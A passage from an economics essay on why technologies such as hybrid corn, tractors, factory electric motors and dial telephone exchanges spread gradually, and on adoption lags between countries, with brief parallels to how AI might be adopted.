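The returns varied widely, in a way the simple threshold model would not predict. Farmers who always used hybrids had positive but moderate gains. Those who switched in and out had gains near zero, which makes sense if they were so close to the break-even point that small changes could tip them either way. The largest estimated yield gains were for a group that never used hybrids. Poor infrastructure made seed costly for these farmers to obtain, and Suri concludes that this cost is why they stayed with the old seed. The estimate for this group depends more on the straight-line assumption than the others do, because nobody observed these farmers growing hybrids.

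If Suri is right, ranking farmers by how much hybrids would raise their yields would be a poor way to predict who switches first. This is consistent with the threshold model if the advantage is measured net of each farmer's own costs. Costs can be as uneven as yields, and gains and costs can offset each other. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1. If they are unrelated, the net advantage has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the farmers with the largest gains also tend to face the highest costs, with a correlation of 0.8, it is only about 0.6. The first transition would take more than twice as long as the second, even though the standard deviation of gains alone is 1 in both cases.

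## The farm tractor and the horse

The tractor's advantage varied from farm to farm, as hybrid corn's did, and also from job to job on the same farm, because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. Ford's Fordson, launched in 1917, was the first big commercial success, and by the early 1920s it accounted for about three-quarters of American tractor sales. It worked with existing plows, harrows and grain harvesters. But it sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it couldn't drive through a field of growing corn without destroying the crop. Corn farmers still needed horses for cultivating (weeding and loosening the soil between the rows).

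Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 observer's estimate that these "fixed-tread" tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. The operations they couldn't do in corn took four to six horses, and five or six horses could work the whole farm without a tractor. A tractor would have freed one or two horses at most, so the observer concluded that buying one wasn't worth the money. Another observer that year found tractors on only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states.

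### One job that keeps the team

A horse eats whether or not it works. If a farmer has to keep a team to cultivate corn, the same horses can also plow for little extra cost. A tractor that only plows saves some of the farmer's time but none of the feed, so its advantage at plowing depends on whether it can also cultivate. Once a tractor can do the last job that requires horses, the farmer can sell the whole team and save all the feed at once. Economists who study growth call that last job a bottleneck.

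An invented farm budget shows the size of the effect. Suppose a farm has five jobs, each needing the full team of horses at some point in the year, and the team costs $600 a year to keep. A tractor costs $400 a year, including fuel, and saves $60 of labor on each job it takes over. Manufacturers improve it steadily, so it can do one more job every three years. The last column shows what would happen if the farmer could instead hire horses for $120 a job.

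| Year | Jobs the tractor can do | Labor saved | Horse upkeep saved | Net gain from a tractor | Net gain if horses are for hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $60 | $0 | −$340 | −$220 |
| 6 | 2 | $120 | $0 | −$280 | −$40 |
| 9 | 3 | $180 | $0 | −$220 | +$140 |
| 12 | 4 | $240 | $0 | −$160 | +$320 |
| 15 | 5 | $300 | $600 | +$500 | +$500 |

A farmer who owns his horses has no reason to buy a tractor until year 15, when he buys one and sells all the horses. A farmer who hires horses buys a tractor in year 9 and gives up the horses job by job, even though the tractor improves at the same rate in both cases.

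If the tractor is cheaper, the farmer buys it sooner but sells the horses no earlier. At $200 a year, the tractor is worth having in year 12, for a gain of $40, and the farm then keeps both tractor and horses for three years. Even if the tractor were free, he couldn't sell a single horse before year 15.

Real farms were less rigid, since a farmer could sell part of a team. How much he saved depended on how many horses he still needed for the remaining jobs at their busiest, and for corn he needed nearly all of them.

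Differences between tasks lengthen the transition in the simple threshold model, but on a farm like this one they only delay it. The length of the transition across many farms depends on how much they vary in the date when a tractor can do the last job that needs horses. If that date has a standard deviation of two years, the share of farms that have replaced their horses takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90%, whether the tractor could do its first job three years earlier or thirty. Neighbors who all grow corn need the same improvement, so one new machine could replace all of their horses at the same time.

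### Wheat counties and corn counties

That machine was International Harvester's Farmall. The company had begun work on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only on money that the company's president had set aside. The Farmall went on sale in 1925, with high clearance, adjustable wheels and a shaft that could drive other implements. Competitors soon copied it. From 1925 to 1930 the four most important manufacturers built about 759,000 fixed-tread tractors and 146,000 general-purpose ones. Over the next ten years they built 167,000 fixed-tread tractors and 816,000 general-purpose ones.

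Gross used this change to test whether the missing ability had held back corn farms. He took census figures on tractor ownership in 1,033 counties across twelve Midwestern states, and measured the share of each county's farmland in wheat and in corn in 1925. He then estimated how growth in tractor ownership varied with each crop's share. Because he compared changes within counties, lasting differences between them, such as soil, could not alone explain the result.

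| Period | Extra growth in ownership per point of farmland in wheat | Extra growth in ownership per point of farmland in corn |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1930 | 0.44 points | 0.02 points |
| 1930–1940 | 0.04 points | 0.41 points |

In the late 1920s, tractor ownership rose about 4.4 percentage points more in a county with ten percentage points more of its land in wheat, while extra corn made almost no difference. The pattern reversed in the 1930s, and by 1940 the two crops were associated with about the same total gain since 1925.

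The reversal remains after controlling for farm size, horses and mules, spending on labor, mortgage debt, climate, distance from dealers and New Deal relief. These controls reduce the wheat lead in the first period from 0.42 to 0.30 and increase the corn lead in the second from 0.38 to 0.49. The 1940 census also recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor. Tractor owners in corn counties were much less likely to have a model from before 1930, as we would expect if they had waited for the new design.

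An older explanation, from the historian Sally Clarke, is that Corn Belt farmers couldn't get credit until the New Deal. Gross points out that farmers in the Dakotas led the way in buying tractors in the 1920s despite very high foreclosure rates. Also, by 1930 around 80% of Midwestern farms had a car, but only about 25% had a tractor.

Corn farmers also bought tractors in the 1920s. Ownership in the average county rose from 15% to 27% of farms between 1925 and 1930, and the extra growth linked to wheat accounts for only about 3.4 of those 12 points. Corn counties kept pace with counties that grew neither crop, and 29% of Iowa farms had a tractor in 1930. Gross writes that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms "at any price". That may be right, but many corn farmers evidently found a tractor worth having alongside their horses. He estimates that if tractors had spread with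 corn as they did with wheat, ownership in the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930 and hardly different in 1940. The missing ability delayed adoption on corn farms by several years, after which they caught up.

Cultivating seems to have mattered more than harvesting. By 1940, 55% of Iowa's farms had a tractor, but at most about 10% had a mechanical corn harvester.

Gross also offers a model of why the tractor's abilities were so uneven. A manufacturer first develops a machine for uses where the equipment it works with already exists, as plows and grain harvesters did for the Fordson. Manufacturers invest too little in a general-purpose design because it costs more to develop and part of the benefit goes to the companies that make implements for it. In this model, the unevenness depends partly on what manufacturers choose to work on, and a single successful design can remove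 much of it.

### Better tractors and higher wages

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) explains the slow spread of tractors without any bottleneck. In its model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land in perfect markets, so nobody has to keep a team of horses all year for one job. Each year farmers choose the cheapest mix, which changes for two main reasons. First, tractors got better. An index of their quality, estimated from how prices varied with features, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Second, labor became more expensive. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labor, so higher wages favored tractors.

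In the model, tractor power and horse power are close but imperfect substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 5.46, so when tractor power becomes 1% cheaper relative to horse power, farmers increase the ratio of tractor power to horse power by about 5.5%. Gradual changes in cost therefore change the mix gradually, and a well-informed farmer would choose to adopt tractors slowly.

The model closely follows the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the beginning and end of that period, so only the path in between tests the model. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and with tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it gives far too few. The model is less accurate for horses, which disappear faster after 1940 than they did in reality. Farmers may have had reasons to keep horses that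 the model leaves out.

Differences between counties can distinguish the two explanations, whereas national totals can't, because both predict slow growth. In an early draft, Manuelli and Seshadri (2003) say that their model predicts the total number of tractors but not which farms have them. Rising wages and general improvements in tractors would have encouraged both wheat and corn farmers to buy them, so these factors don't obviously explain why wheat counties pulled ahead for five years and corn counties caught up over the next ten. Wages also fit the timing poorly, since farm wages fell by half at the start of the decade in which corn counties caught up. The newer tractors in corn counties are further evidence against this explanation.

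The wage explanation fits the 1940s better. By then the design of tractors had largely settled, and ownership grew most in counties with little wheat or corn, many of which grew hay. Gross himself thinks the likely cause was the wartime labor shortage, as the farm population fell by about a fifth. American farms had about 1 million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960, so much of the growth came while labor was getting more expensive. Early tractors' inability to cultivate corn explains why wheat farms adopted them first, but it can't explain most of the forty-year rise.

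### How fast the horses left

Gross's figures count tractors, so they show that an unfinished job delayed buying but not that finishing it released the horses suddenly. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, have figures for both. In 1940, fifteen years after the Farmall went on sale, about four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. The change after that was much faster. These are the shares of farms in Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin:

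| Year | Horses or mules only | Both | Tractor only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 40% | 34% | 6% | 20% |
| 1945 | 23% | 39% | 17% | 21% |
| 1950 | 13% | 26% | 43% | 17% |
| 1954 | 5% | 16% | 64% | 15% |

As on the invented farm with the cheap tractor, farmers used both tractors and horses for a period before giving up the horses. That period lasted well over a decade, even in a region where many farms grew the same crops. One reason is that some farms still needed horses after tractors could cultivate, because tractors couldn't take over much of the hauling until rubber tires arrived in 1932. According to Olmstead and Rhode, most farms stopped needing horses in the early 1940s. Many farmers were also fond of their horses and kept old ones that were no longer useful.

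As tractors spread, horses also became cheaper to use. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, and lower crop prices reduced the cost of feed. Manuelli and Seshadri find that keeping horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes their results, because the price of the animal is a small part of the cost of horse power. This doesn't fully answer Olmstead and Rhode, whose argument also depends on cheaper feed.

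The replacement looks much more abrupt in the figures for new investment. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. Horses then made up only 15 to 30% of new power capacity on farms, although just 7% of farms had a tractor in 1925. Breeders had to consider what a horse would be worth years later, while farmers could keep using the animals they already had. The average age of these animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Farmers bought seed every year, so they had no old stock to keep using when hybrid seed arrived. Iowa had nearly finished switching to hybrids by 1940, when little more than half of its farms had a tractor.

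Cotton allows a rough comparison between keeping a team all year and hiring by the job, with people in place of horses. Until the 1940s there was no practical machine for picking cotton. In most of the South, landowners secured pickers through year-round tenancy and sharecropping contracts. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose work Gross summarizes, argues that this made mechanization all-or-nothing, because a landowner had to replace whole workers rather than single tasks. In Texas and Oklahoma, migrant workers could come just for the harvest, so farmers could use tractors for everything before it. Between 1930 and 1940, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 6% to 15% in the census region that includes those two states, but only from 2% to 4% in the region made up of Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Farmers in both regions could buy the same machines, but labor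 contracts may not account for the whole gap, since small farms and cheap horses also discouraged tractors in the South.

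## Electric motors in factories and automatic telephone exchanges

Farmers could use tractors on their existing fields. But manufacturers got little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories, and the telephone company AT&T had to change almost every part of its business before machines could connect its calls. Switching costs like these could slow adoption even if every factory and exchange stood to gain the same amount, so they are an alternative to uneven gains as an explanation for slow adoption.

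### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, that ran the length of each floor's ceiling. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts overhead turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) collects engineers' estimates of the share of the engine's power used just to turn the shafts, which range from about a third to three-quarters.

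Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but the friction and the layout stayed the same. The change couldn't have saved much money either, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Devine puts the whole cost of driving machinery at less than 10%, probably nearer 5%.

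In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. Workers could stop one group while the rest kept running, and a shop no longer had to line up with the main shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, a saving of less than 1% of production costs.

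Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel where the belts had been. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30% with the same space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of these reports, but even half that gain would have been worth more to a manufacturer than eliminating the cost of power.

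### Growth before replacement

Devine gives the total capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing and the share that came from electric motors. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Share from motors | Motors (million horsepower) | Steam, water and other direct drive (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 5.8 |
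| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | just under 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Steam and water lost most of their share of factory power, although manufacturers had about as much steam and water capacity in 1929 as in 1899, and more in 1919. Electric motors mainly supplied the growth of industry until the 1920s, when they began to replace existing engines on a large scale. Similarly, horse breeders cut back long before farmers gave up their animals.

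These figures measure installed capacity rather than work done. Because unit drive needed much more capacity, they probably overstate how much of the work motors were doing by 1929.

The gain in productivity came later than the motors. Between 1909 and 1919 the motors' share more than doubled, but output per hour in manufacturing rose by only 12%. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%. Paul David used this history in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. An observer in 1900 could have drawn the same discouraging conclusion about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. David argued that manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the benefit, and that it seldom paid to replace a plant that still worked. He called factory electrification "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart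 2024, *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*).

Much else changed in the 1920s, so electricity can't account for the whole surge. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that David and later researchers attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electricity.

### Which factories switched first

A factory's advantage from electricity depended partly on what it made. Printers and makers of cloth and clothing were early users because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed, and in 1889 printing and publishing had over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing. The advantage also depended on how much power the factory used. Small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, so in 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users and more expensive for large ones.

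A factory's age and layout also mattered. A company building a new factory could design it around motors. The Keating Wheel Company did this in 1897 with a plant whose six wings stood at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have made line shafts very awkward. Companies with working engines were reluctant to scrap them, and a shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

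Damron measured some of these differences using reports that 714 North Carolina cotton mills made to the state between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that converted raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that didn't. The comparison follows the same mills over time, so it accounts for lasting differences between them, such as better management.

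Fully electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if old equipment made it harder to adopt a better layout. This evidence is weaker than the before-and-after comparison because it compares different mills, and the reports don't record whether a mill used group or unit drive.

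Steam-powered mills converted sooner than water-powered ones, which already had cheap energy. Larger mills also converted sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more cloth. In 1891, by contrast, small users had the most to gain, so a factory's place in the order of adoption could change as the technology did. Mills that were already more productive did not convert any sooner.

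In other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away. Between 30 and 70 kilometers, distance made no clear difference. Corporations were more likely to have electricity than partnerships or individual owners, mostly because they had more capital.

After 1915, new cotton mills overwhelmingly started with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not. Three of those 19 had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. An industry's age could slow electrification across a whole region in the same way. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77% of their power from electric utilities, while those in Massachusetts, where the industry was older, bought 41%.

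### Spread or switching cost?

In the threshold model, a switching cost that is the same for everyone delays a transition without making it longer. If average advantage grows by 0.25 a year, raising everyone's switching cost by 1 delays every switch by four years.

Fitting the model's bell curve to Devine's shares puts 10% at about 1903, and extending the pace of the 1920s puts 90% at about 1936. The first factory motors date from about 1883, so a common switching cost could explain part of the twenty years before 10%, along with weak early motors and the lack of power stations. It can't explain why the rise from 10% to 90% took another 33 years. A rise that slow requires differences between factories, or an advantage that grew slowly.

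Even for cotton mills in a single state, North Carolina, the same calculation gives about 21 years from 10% to 90%. Differences between industries and regions might then account for about a third of the national figure, though the comparison is rough because the North Carolina series counts mills with any electricity and the national one counts horsepower.

One likely reason is that their equipment was of different ages. Suppose a redesigned factory costs $100,000 and saves $8,000 a year, and owners want a 10% return. An owner whose old plant runs well won't build it, because the investment would have to earn $10,000 a year. An owner whose old plant needs $40,000 of repairs will, because the new factory costs only $60,000 more than repairing the old one, and $8,000 is more than 10% of that. If every plant lasts thirty years and their ages are evenly spread, adoption takes 24 years to rise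 from 10% to 90% of plants, even though electricity is worth the same to all of them.

Switching cost and spread therefore overlap, because a cost that varies with the age of a plant is a form of spread, even when the technology works equally well everywhere. But this variation matters only while the advantage is moderate. If the new factory saved $12,000 a year, every owner in the example would rebuild at once, whatever the state of the old plant. Damron had no direct figures for the cost of conversion, so we can't tell from his results how close real mills were to that point.

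### Automatic telephone exchanges

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T converted its last exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why automation took almost ninety years. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so two common explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

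For the first thirty years, AT&T was slow to adopt automatic exchanges largely because it had built its business around operators. Operators connected calls, timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Telephone numbers in large cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but couldn't dial. AT&T put letters on the dial so callers could enter the start of the name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new rates.

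The machines weren't ready either. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings, and automatic switching took about another decade to match operators in speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company began recommending it for large cities.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might not automate one task at a time. Costs are lower when connected tasks use the same method, all manual or all automatic. As an invented example, suppose handling a call costs 80 cents when operators do the switching and the rest of the business is set up for them. Automating only the switching could raise the cost to 85 cents, because billing and directories would still be set up for operators. Automating everything could lower it to 50 cents. The company gains nothing from partial automation, much like a mill that added a motor but kept its steam engine, or a corn farmer whose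 tractor couldn't cultivate.

By the 1920s AT&T had a procedure it could repeat from town to town, but it needed almost sixty more years to finish, mainly because of the size of the exchanges. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million possible connections, and a service area with 45,000 has over a billion. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in big cities, and machines saved the most there.

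| City's first conversion to dial | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,000 |
| Not by April 1940 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities had converted at least in part. The share was 79% for the next fifty, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

This is close to what the threshold model describes, with a break-even size that fell over time. In the table, the average size of newly converted cities halves about every four years. At that pace, places with 2,000 people, like Santa Catalina, would have converted around 1950. The war halted new installations for a few years, but Feigenbaum and Gross think the war and the Depression were too brief to explain why the last conversions came so late. They suggest that the equipment may have improved more slowly over time, which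 would have delayed conversion at small exchanges.

Some of Strowger's first customers, however, were small rural companies outside AT&T. They found it hard to staff a switchboard day and night, and the alternative to a machine was often no service at night, so even a mediocre machine was worth having.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow to cut costs. But regulators let it raise rates to cover new investment, so it had good reason to install expensive equipment. Automation took about as long under the state-owned telephone services of Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991).

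The national change to automatic exchanges was gradual, but most towns switched all at once. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by between a third and a half after conversion. AT&T's engineers had expected the need for operators to fall by 70 to 80%. Telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls and information, and they hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

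### What came from physical plant and what from organization

A common objection to these comparisons is that AI needs no such rebuilding. A company can start using an AI model over the internet in an afternoon, without altering its buildings or machinery. Suppliers still have to build the data centers and power stations, much as they increasingly generated the electricity that manufacturers used after 1910.

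The objection is strongest against the slow final stage of each transition. Old factories kept their line shafts because they had already paid for them, and small exchanges kept their operators because they had too few calls to justify the equipment. Both reasons apply much less to a company that pays for AI by usage. It may still have a fixed cost for connecting the AI to its records and checking the results, which would be a greater burden for small firms.

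The difficulty of reorganizing accounts for more of the early delay. Changing how AT&T numbered its telephones, billed its customers and divided up its operators' work would have been hard even if the switches had been free. In factories, much of the gain came from rearranging the work, which took know-how as well as motors. From 1905 Detroit Edison, an electric utility, lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering for free, presumably because cheap power alone wasn't persuading them.

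The same problem can arise with computers. When the U.S. Internal Revenue Service automated tax return processing in the 1960s, it needed a new system for identifying taxpayers and moved work from local branches to central offices. Feigenbaum and Gross expect AI to spread quickly where it fits into an existing process, as in detecting payment fraud, and slowly where it requires a new one. Rinehart draws a similar lesson from telephones and electric motors. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI to the dynamo and notes that economies have usually been slow to absorb such technologies.

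But organizational obstacles don't necessarily make a transition gradual. AT&T worked out its numbering plan once and could then use it everywhere, so that work delayed all its exchanges together. If AI users face a similar problem and can copy one another's solution, adoption could start late and then go quickly. Adoption will be more gradual if each hospital or law firm has to work out its own solution, because the effort required will vary.

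AI could also lower these costs itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records or plan a new division of work. Switching costs would then fall as AI improved. AI would have less influence over delays caused by regulators and customers, whose agreement AT&T also needed.

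## Adoption lags between countries

Good hybrid seed reached Alabama twelve years after it reached Iowa. Delays between countries were often much longer. A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies, from steamships to cellphones, in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years.

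### Dating arrival from a usage curve

Few countries recorded when someone first used a technology or what share of firms had it. Comin and Hobijn instead inferred the arrival date from the shape of the curve of yearly totals, such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships or the number of cars. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), has the details.

They treat a technology as a growing set of versions, such as successive models of tractor. An extra version adds a lot when a country has only a few, and little when it has many, so use grows quickly after arrival and then more slowly. If the technology arrived in year T, use in year t follows

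log(use) = a + log(GDP) + b·t + c·[0.3·log(t − T) − 0.7·log(GDP per person)]

The parameters b and c are estimated from American data and applied to every country, while a and the arrival date T differ by country. Ten years after arrival, log(t − T) rises by about 0.1 a year, but after fifty years it rises by only 0.02 a year. A curve that is still steep and bending therefore indicates a recent arrival, and a nearly straight curve indicates an early arrival. Having few ships or cars lowers a country's estimated a but does not change its estimated T.

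For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. In the model, a country keeps taking up newer versions with the same delay, and the lag estimates that delay, so the arrival dates are not when each country got its first steamship. The Japanese figure is doubtful, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet and the fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in its tonnage.

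Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because those estimates put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This happened where records were poor or started late, and in some African countries that went through civil war or decolonization. Many of the missing cases are old technologies in poor countries, so the average lag for poor countries is probably too short.

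The lags had a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 version. Differences between technologies explain 66% of the variation, and differences between countries explain about half of the rest, bringing the total to 83%. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

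Some technologies are exceptions to this trend. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon solar cell in 1954. A lag counted from invention includes the years when a technology was hardly worth using anywhere, so we have to compare countries with one another to see how uneven the delays were. Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years but a standard deviation between countries of only one year, which would mean that they arrived almost everywhere at once after a long wait. However, the figures cover only 21 countries, and the underlying data begin in 2010, which is also the average adoption year implied by the lag.

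### Arrival and intensity of use

Vietnam reached the 1980 American level of personal computer use in 1994, according to Fink and colleagues. A country can fall behind like this because computers arrived later, or because they arrived on time but in smaller numbers. The following invented figures, in computers per 100 office workers, show the difference.

| Year | Rich country | Poor country where computers arrive ten years later | Poor country where they arrive on time but use is half as high |
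|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 2000 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 2010 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 2020 | 84 | 80 | 42 |

In 2000 the country with the late start has fewer computers. By 2020 it has nearly caught up with the rich country, while the other is at the level the rich country passed in the mid-1990s. A late start shifts the adoption curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. Real countries can differ in both ways. Steam and motor ships are estimated to have arrived later in Japan than in Argentina, but Japan went on to use them more.

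In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated both shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is among them, with the rest. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the others. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55% of the Western level to about 24%.

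The table gives their estimates for six technologies. The averages in the last column include the Western countries.

| Technology | Invention | Years to reach 10% of countries | Years to reach 90% of countries | Average intensity, Western level = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 21 | 180 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 4 | 92 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 16 | 71 | 48% |
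| Cars | 1885 | 6 | 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 17 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 3 | 9 | 47% |

The telephone took 88 years to go from a tenth of these countries to nine-tenths, and the personal computer took six. Some of this narrowing may come from the data, which end in the early 2000s, too early to show a lag of more than about twenty years for the internet. But in most countries with usable estimates, the lag was well below that limit.

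The evidence that intensity has diverged is weaker. Outside the West, a technology's invention date explains 41% of the variation in lags (in logarithms) but only 11% of the variation in intensity. Cars have a lower average intensity than the internet, although they are a century older. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline in intensity fitted somewhat better than a single drop around 1860.

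The percentages are an index of productivity, so an intensity of 50% does not mean half as many machines. With the parameters Comin and Mestieri use, a country with an index 1% lower produces about 4.6% less with the technology, other things being equal. Gaps in use can therefore be much wider than gaps in the index. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries typically differ about five times as much in their use of a technology as in income per person.

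### Low advantage or high barriers?

A country may adopt late because the technology is worth less there, or because people who would benefit can't get it.

In lecture slides, the economist Nancy Stokey (2018) emphasizes wages. In her model, every country buys equipment from the same suppliers at about the same price. The old method uses only labor and the new one uses labor and equipment, so adopting the new method is profitable only where wages are high enough relative to the cost of the equipment.

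Suppose a machine costs $5,000 a year everywhere and replaces one worker. It saves $15,000 a year where a worker earns $20,000, but adds $3,000 a year to costs where a worker earns $2,000. Employers in the poorer country have no reason to buy it, even if they know all about it and can easily borrow the money. If wages there grow by 5% a year, the machine becomes worth buying after about 19 years. If its price falls by 10% a year instead, the wait is about 9 years.

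The same reasoning gives one explanation for shorter lags. Suppose the natural logarithm of wages has a standard deviation of 1 across countries, so a country one standard deviation above another has wages 2.7 times as high. If the price of equipment relative to wages falls by 4.9% a year, the equipment takes about 51 years to spread from 10% to 90% of countries. If it falls by 14% a year, the spread takes about 17 years. Computers improved and fell in price very quickly, so they could have reached countries within a few years of each other even if wages remained as unequal as before.

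Wages are less useful for explaining household purchases. Comin and Mestieri's data include cars and telephones, which people often buy for themselves and which are harder to afford on a low income, whatever they are worth to the buyer. To test whether this could explain their results, Comin and Mestieri replaced their main assumption, that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, with an estimate from American, British and French history. In that estimate, demand rose by about 1.6 to 2% for each 1% rise in income. With this estimate, lags still converged and intensity still diverged, though intensity outside the West fell by 0.44% instead of 0.50% for each year later a technology was invented.

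The effect of skills on adoption is harder to separate from the effect of wages. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews a study by Francesco Caselli and John Coleman of computer imports between 1970 and 1990. Among countries that did not export computers, imports were about 5% higher for each additional percentage point of the population with more than primary schooling. Educated workers may get more out of a computer, which would raise its advantage. But countries with more schooling also tend to have higher wages, which would encourage employers to buy computers anyway. Stokey notes that in a related study of nine kinds of equipment, schooling and income could both be proxies for wages.

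Infrastructure and policy can hold back a technology even where wages favor it. A truck is of little use without roads, and an industry threatened by a new technology may persuade the government to restrict it. Comin and Mestieri include both infrastructure and policy in their measure of intensity and don't try to separate them. Good policy can also help a poorer country adopt a technology faster than a richer one. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency WIPO, genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because approval was simpler there.

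We can't tell from the adoption lags alone how much each cause matters. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a bigger market raises the cost of adopting a technology as much as it raises the benefit. They therefore attribute a long lag to high barriers by assumption, whereas in Stokey's model low wages could explain the same lag.

Stokey points out a further problem with intensity. Comin and Mestieri measure use relative to the whole economy, so a country that makes little steel will appear to use steel furnaces less intensively, even if all its steelworks have the latest kind.

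The order in which countries adopt technologies suggests that broad national conditions matter. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that much the same countries lead in one technology after another, which would be surprising if each technology suited different countries. But the order can change. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted those invented after 1950 about as early as rich countries did.

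### Arrival without replacement

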